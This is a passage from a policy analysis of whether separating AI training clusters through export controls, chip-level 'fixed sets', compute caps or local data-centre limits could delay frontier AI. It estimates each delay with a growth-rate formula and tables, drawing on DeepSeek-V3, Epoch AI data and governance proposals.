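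*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that a training step took 19.9 seconds, of which the chips spent 2.1 waiting for work to reach them through the pipeline. The cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day, so the full 14.8 trillion would take 54 days. The chips achieved 39% or 44% of their peak speed, depending on which operations one counts. NVIDIA's single-site test in Chicago, where the export limit didn't apply, achieved 51% with a dense model. DeepSeek's percentages are somewhat inflated because they are measured against the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while the chips did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which can run twice as fast.

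DeepSeek trained V3, a strong model, at a respectable speed with links less than half as fast as the H100's. Nobody has published a run of V3 on H100s with full-speed links, though, so it isn't known how much the slower links delayed training. The run was also fairly small, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the computation used for Grok 4. The limit might have slowed a larger run on the same chips more.

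A shortage of chips may have held DeepSeek back more than slow links did. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". With eight times as many chips at the same efficiency, DeepSeek could have finished its 54-day training run in a week, or trained a much larger model in the same time.

Slow links cost more when a finished model answers questions. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* works through a case in which each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts (the chosen eight and one that all tokens share) as a list of about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

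time to exchange = (1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ bandwidth

At 50 GB/s this takes 121 microseconds. At 900 GB/s, the speed in one of NVIDIA's newer 72-chip racks, it takes 6.7 microseconds. Each of the model's 61 layers needs twice that time, which limits a single answer to 67 tokens per second at 50 GB/s or about 1,200 at 900 GB/s. Both limits are theoretical maximums. The slower speed is that of an ordinary network between servers, which the American rule hadn't slowed. A rule that did slow every link in a cluster could therefore delay long chains of reasoning much more than it delayed training.

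### From slower links to separate clusters

DeepSeek's experience is weak evidence about clusters that are far apart. Even after the cut, one H800 could send 1,600 Gb/s (200 GB/s) to its neighbours, 160 times the capacity of a 10 Gb/s business internet line, which a whole site might have to share. The chips were also close together, so a small message between servers took under 4 microseconds. Over 1,000 km of fibre it would take 5 milliseconds, more than a thousand times as long. V3's chips exchange tokens in almost every layer, so DeepSeek's methods would work badly if one replica were spread over that distance.

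The DeepSeek case is more useful as evidence about how developers respond. The fifth premise of the separation argument is that developers can't work around the problem, but DeepSeek did work around it by redesigning both its model and its software. However, DeepSeek still had a link that it could use more carefully, and strict separation would leave developers without one.

American officials lost confidence in link speed as a test before V3 existed. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that "interconnect bandwidth" would no longer decide which chips needed a licence (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The bureau explained in the revised rule that some chips below the old thresholds could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown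 University, points out that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around the link-speed threshold.

The new rule restricts any chip that scores at least 4,800 on the computing test, regardless of its links. It also restricts chips that score at least 1,600 if they pack enough computing into each square millimetre.

Physical closeness still mattered in the part of the rules that restricts sales for use in Chinese supercomputers. The bureau defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a cube about 10.5 metres on each side. When a company asked what the definition covered, the bureau replied that it meant thousands of processors in the same location with fast connections, and that computers linked over the internet across long distances would not count.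 Like the separation argument, the definition treats tightly connected chips as more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments bring networking back into export controls and look at both the equipment that connects chips inside a server and the speed of the chips' memory, to control large-scale training more precisely. DeepSeek's results suggest that such a limit would have to be much tighter than the one the United States tried.

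### Hardware that would keep clusters apart

A stricter approach limits which chips can communicate with each other. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described this idea in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). The manufacturer would assign each chip to a "fixed set", and the chip would exchange data at high speed only with others in its set. A customer could buy a small system for running models, but couldn't combine many of them to train a very large model.

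Fixed sets would come close to strict separation. Links within a set would run at full speed, so a developer would not need DeepSeek's redesign, but links to the outside would be too slow for even the best schedule to help much. Scher and Thiergart's version would allow 128 chips per set and about 1 Mb/s to the outside. That is far stricter than the export rule, under which the H800's links were 2.25 times slower than the H100's. In DeepSeek's cluster, 128 chips could together send about 51 Tb/s to other servers, 51 million times the proposed limit. At 1 Mb/s, a single exchange of Llama 3.1 405B's 810 GB gradient would take 75 days.

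The right limit would still depend on training methods, because a given limit is less restrictive for methods that need less communication. Governments would also need the makers of nearly all AI chips to cooperate, and chips already in use would lack the new hardware.

Other proposals limit the size of clusters or training runs rather than the links between clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, governments would register every cluster with more computing power than about 16 H100s and keep those clusters in facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

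A limit on total FLOP applies however the chips are connected. A company with 300,000 perfectly linked chips in one hall still could not legally train a model that exceeded the limit. The limit would cause any delay, and separating the clusters would add little to it.

This kind of plan usually centralises chips in a few places, because inspectors have to find and check them. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would fill about 52 sites of 300,000 each, but more than 120,000 buildings if each held a group of 128. Fixed sets could work in either arrangement, since thousands of them could stand side by side in a monitored hall without exchanging training data. A government that wanted separate networks therefore wouldn't need to scatter the chips across many buildings, and would have good reason to avoid doing so.

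### Local limits on data centres

Some American voters have chosen limits on size for different reasons. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres and supported restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other towns, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres.

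Voters were worried about how data centres would affect their neighbourhoods rather than about AGI. Trapnell lists water and electricity use, noise, land use and the strain on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds energy bills and local control.

Many AI companies want sites larger than 25 megawatts, according to MultiState's review of state legislation, so a limit at that level would constrain them, but it would still allow a substantial cluster. In Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt network, each chip accounts for about 2.7 kilowatts, so a 25-megawatt site could run about 9,000 chips. That is more than four times the number of H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3, and each chip would be faster than an H800.

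These local rules also allow companies to connect their sites, so they encourage multi-site training rather than strict separation. Lorica (2026) considers replacing one 1-gigawatt campus with forty 25-megawatt sites, which might be able to use spare capacity on existing grids, in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*.

Lorica finds that small sites can still have power problems. In a simulation of San Francisco's grid, two AI sites totalling 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. In a model of a 25-megawatt site near Houston, there was plenty of spare capacity at night but almost none on summer afternoons. Regulators may also treat small sites as large. About half of the 55 pricing plans in one analysis set the threshold for large users at 25 megawatts or lower. In parts of the eastern United States, a new rule counts related facilities within a mile of each other as one when their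 combined demand reaches 50 megawatts.

Lorica cites two recent experiments in distributed training with opposite results. Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters in clusters 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, in the United States and Asia, over a 25 Gb/s connection. The clusters exchanged updates infrequently, and the company reported slightly better results than its baseline. The other experiment trained a model across three supercomputers, and it performed worse than a centrally trained one. Lorica warns against comparing the two results directly because the models and methods differed.

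A company might also respond to local limits by moving its campus to a more welcoming town, so the votes could slow construction without making sites smaller. Wider restrictions would be harder to avoid. Lorica reports, for example, that the incoming governor of Texas has promised to pause approvals of new data centres. Such a pause would restrict the total supply of computing power, which could delay AI whether or not the remaining clusters were connected.

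### Whether dispersal weakens oversight

Anyone who wants governments to slow AI deliberately has a reason to prefer a few very large clusters. Kryś and colleagues point out that large data centres are easy to detect and that only a few companies own them. A government that knows where the chips are can count them, ask their owners how they are used and, in an emergency, order the owners to switch them off.

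Strict separation would depend on the same powers, because somebody would have to check that the clusters exchanged no training traffic. Governments would find separation harder to enforce if the world's chips were first scattered among thousands of owners. For people who favour separation because they want delay, this difficulty is a more serious objection than any based on bandwidth calculations.

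Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about pooled training. If a network of volunteers ever ran without a central server or organiser, a government would have nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. They think publishing a model's weights is less of a problem, because running the model at scale still takes clusters that most people can't afford. A large enough pool of chips could remove that obstacle. They note that supporters of decentralised AI, including Long, recognise this "no off-switch" problem but haven't found a clear solution. Rules that apply to training runs above a certain number of FLOP also become harder to enforce when no single provider can see the whole run.

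These concerns apply much less to a company with several data centres. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about oversight were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough computing power for a leading model, even by combining several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already knew which customers rented large amounts of computing power. The sites would still be too big to hide, and laying fibre between them would be conspicuous.

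Heim and Pilz's reply depends on there being few owners, so it doesn't apply to a large pool of volunteers. But no such pool yet matches the scale of the leading developers. Kryś and colleagues expect big companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful method that pooled projects invent. They recommend judging pooled training by how much danger it adds beyond that from existing models. If pooled models remain far behind and society develops good defences, governments may not need to intervene.

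Reinforcement learning could make even companies' training harder to observe. Transformer reports that a developer relying on it might no longer need huge sites or large fibre projects. Fibre would then be a weaker sign of training, but the developer would still be a known company, so a government could ask it for information. In 2025 Erdil cautioned that researchers still understood reinforcement learning less well than pre-training.

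Concentration is also dangerous, because a few companies or governments that could switch off most of the world's AI could also decide who gets to use it. Kryś and colleagues take seriously the argument that wide access to AI, through cheap models with many owners, could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. They don't take a position on whether decentralising AI would be good overall.

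Kryś and colleagues also think that AI could advance significantly if developers could train on data that is now out of reach. Many people and organisations hold recordings, messages or vehicle data that they wouldn't hand to an AI company. Training methods that leave the data with its owner could make use of it, and would let countries cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad. Many supporters of decentralisation would welcome this progress, but it would work against anyone hoping to delay AGI by spreading out the chips.

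## How long a delay separation could cause

Separation can weaken a training run in two ways. Slow links waste some of the chips' time, and a cut between clusters leaves each run with fewer chips. Either loss turns into a delay because the largest runs keep growing, so a developer who falls behind reaches any given size later. If the computation in these runs grows by a factor g each year, losing a factor k costs

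delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) puts growth in compute at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, losing a factor of 5 in compute would delay a developer by a year.

When one company trains across several sites with slow links, using DiLoCo on eight replicas loses a factor of about 1.5 by Epoch AI's estimate, which means a delay of 3 months. Good fibre makes the loss much smaller. NVIDIA lost 4% of its speed between Chicago and Virginia, which means a delay of nine days.

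The rough factor of 6 for 10,000 replicas would cause a delay of 13 months. It applies to pooled training, and only if the pool has as many chips as the leading developer would have had. No pool has close to that many.

Strict separation would cause a 17-month delay if the largest cluster had a tenth of the chips that a developer would otherwise have used for one run. The factor of 10 is a round number for illustration, but it is plausible, since the largest site in the hypothetical 23-site network has about a twelfth of the total power.

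The growth rate of training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, so a tenfold loss of compute would cause a delay of 15 to 20 months. Companies have also published little about their largest models since early 2025, and the largest known training run is still Grok 4's.

Developers' computing power may also grow more slowly in future, which would lengthen the delay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the total because it used only 10% to 15% of the world's computing power. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, they can grow no faster than the supply. At threefold growth a year, making up a tenfold loss would take 25 months instead of 17.

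### Division between owners

Chips can also be separate because they belong to rival companies. Forethought suggests that combining the computing power of all Western AGI projects would speed up development. If so, the current division of chips among companies already slows the leading project.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), at the end of 2025 OpenAI used chips equal to about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone, so the formula gives a rough estimate that a merged project would be about 9 months ahead. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) reached a similar result for the United States. They estimated that consolidation would give the largest project four to five times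 as much computing power and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year.

Breaking up one company would cause a much shorter delay. If a regulator split OpenAI in half, each half would fall 5 months behind OpenAI's old schedule, but Google DeepMind would then have the most chips, with only 9% fewer than OpenAI had. By the same formula, the frontier would fall back about three weeks. A substantial delay would require dividing all the leading companies at once.

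Dividing the chips might cause less delay than the formula implies, because Forethought lists several effects that could offset the gain from merging. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Merging would also remove some of the competitive pressure that makes companies hurry. Forethought does not estimate the size of these effects and considers the net effect on American speed unclear. Berg and Ho add that very large training runs need preparatory experiments, which take time however many chips a project has.

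### Proportional splits and fixed caps

So far we have assumed that every cluster keeps growing fivefold a year. In that case, splitting computing power proportionally delays a developer once, by a fixed amount of time. Under a fixed cap, the largest permitted training run never grows, so developers can advance only by finding better algorithms and data.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) forecasts when AI agents will complete software tasks that take a person a month. A single setback that halved the length of task agents can handle would delay this by 0.6 years. A lasting slowdown that made this length take twice as long to double would delay it by 4.8 years. The forecast uses the growth rates of early 2025, but at any growth rate a lasting slowdown eventually causes a longer delay than a single setback.

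Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. Under a fixed cap set at a hundredth of what AGI needs, closing the gap takes

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) = 4.2 years

Under a proportional split, algorithms and clusters improve together, so a run becomes effectively 5 × 3 = 15 times as powerful each year. A tenfold loss then delays a capability by

ln(10) ÷ ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

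The developer still needs 17 months to reach the run size it would have had without separation. But better algorithms make a smaller run sufficient, so the capability arrives 7 months before the developer reaches that size.

The table gives the delay for each case, on the assumption that clusters grow fivefold a year unless there is a cap.

| Kind of separation | Loss | Delay with no progress in algorithms | Delay if algorithms improve threefold a year |
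|---|---|---|---|
| One company, eight replicas, slow links | 1.5 | 3 months | 2 months |
| Five owners instead of one merged project | 3.5 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Pool of 10,000 replicas with as many chips as the leader | 6 | 13 months | 8 months |
| Strict separation, clusters a tenth of the size but growing | 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| Fixed cap at a hundredth of what AGI needs | 100 | No end | Up to 4.2 years |

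The delay of 4.2 years is a maximum because it assumes the developers already had enough chips for the run that would build AGI when the cap took effect. If their largest runs were only just reaching the cap, they would have needed another 1.7 years even without it, so the cap would delay them by 2.5 years.

Many real limits would fall between a proportional split and a fixed cap. A town that limits a data centre to 25 megawatts doesn't stop the owner from installing better chips. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, a 100-fold gap would close in 3.2 years. A limit on total FLOP is stricter because better chips don't get around it. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, algorithms would have to improve threefold a year for 5.7 years before a legal training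 run could match Grok 4.

### How fast algorithms improve

Threefold a year may be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at about sixfold by its main method. A newsletter from Epoch AI reviews these and other estimates and offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This range has a huge effect on the fixed cap:

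| Yearly progress in algorithms | Time to close a 100-fold gap under a cap | Delay from a tenfold loss under a proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 12 months |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 10 months |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 7 months |
| Fiftyfold | 14 months | 5 months |

However, progress would probably slow under a cap, because some improvements help only in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale, which a cap would prevent. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10²³.

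Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that better training data accounts for much of the rest. Companies can improve their data without a larger training run, and Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for about a year while training computation grew little.

Progress also depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that better algorithms come only from experiments. In its model, halving the growth in total research computing also halves the growth in the length of task that agents can complete. Under OpenAI's own spending plans, which slow down after about 2028, agents in the model would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast was made in November 2025, so the four-year gap is more informative than the dates.

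The delay from separation depends on whether a rule limits the size of each cluster or the total number of chips. If it limits only cluster size, a company can keep adding clusters and run more experiments, so its algorithms would keep improving even if its training runs stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If training runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, algorithms provide 44% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, so in this model capabilities would advance at a little under half their old pace. If the rule froze the total number of chips and their speed, experiments would stop growing too, and progress would gradually fade.

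### Work that fits in smaller clusters

Most of a developer's computing doesn't need the largest possible cluster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the research budget went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

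Two Chinese companies have since disclosed similar proportions. Denain and Wu calculated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that final runs took 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so inference took a larger share than the year before.

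A company under strict separation could therefore reserve its largest cluster for the final run and move nearly all other work to other clusters. Some experiments would still compete with that run for the largest cluster, because ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale.

The final training run can also be too large for one cluster even if it uses a minority of the company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s during 2024, while OpenAI's total rose from about 100,000 to nearly 400,000. The run probably used between a fifth and half of the chips OpenAI had at the time, yet OpenAI had to combine several clusters for it.

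Single sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, five times that of the largest data centres at the end of 2025. At 30% of peak 16-bit speed, it could complete about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, seven times the total used to train Grok 4. Cutting the links between campuses might therefore cause the owner of such a site little or no delay today. The tenfold loss would apply to a company whose chips are scattered over many smaller sites, or under a rule that breaks up the campuses themselves.

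A developer with too few chips can also train for longer, but this shortens the delay only modestly. If a run would last more than about nine months, the developer does better to wait and start with better chips and methods. Suppose a run would take three months on the full set of chips, and separation leaves the developer a tenth of them. Waiting for the cluster to grow tenfold would delay the run by 17 months. If the developer instead waited nine months, until the cluster had a third of the chips it needs, and then trained for nine months instead of three, the run would finish 15 months late.

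Developers are already using up their room to lengthen training runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach nine months around 2027. It suggests that companies could then keep scaling by spreading runs over more clusters, which strict separation would prevent.

### AI systems that do research

AI systems now do part of the research, which could shorten every delay that depends on algorithms. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for the evaluation organisation METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can accomplish. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the inference.

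Separation would do little to stop AI from speeding up algorithmic progress, since each copy of a model fits inside one cluster. If AI help doubled the pace of that progress, so that a year brought a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one, developers would close a 100-fold gap under a cap in 2.1 years. But doubling researchers' output wouldn't double progress if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume such a bottleneck in their model.

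If software progress doesn't depend on larger training runs, AI systems might improve their own software so quickly that each advance speeds up the next, even without more chips. A cap on cluster size would then mainly delay the start of this process. Epoch AI's newsletter says such a feedback loop is possible but probably won't happen, because much past progress seems to have depended on larger training runs.

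### A capability that needs one very large run

Companies with few chips provide a test of the formula. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Under the formula, a tenfold loss of computing should put Z.ai at least 10 months behind if algorithms improve threefold a year. Yet in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

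This doesn't show that the formula overstates the delay to AGI, because Z.ai could learn from companies that were ahead of it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that smaller developers gain most from distillation (training on the output of a stronger model), and that this probably makes up for having several times less computing power. If separation held back every developer, nobody would have a stronger model to learn from. Distillation also inflates some estimates of algorithmic progress, because it reduces the computing power needed to reach an existing capability but doesn't produce a new one.

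The shorter delays in the table also assume that better algorithms can always replace a larger run. If some essential ability appeared only above a certain amount of training computation, whatever the algorithm, developers would have to wait for their clusters to grow. A tenfold loss under a proportional split would then delay them by the full 17 months, and a fixed cap below the required amount would prevent them from ever developing that ability.
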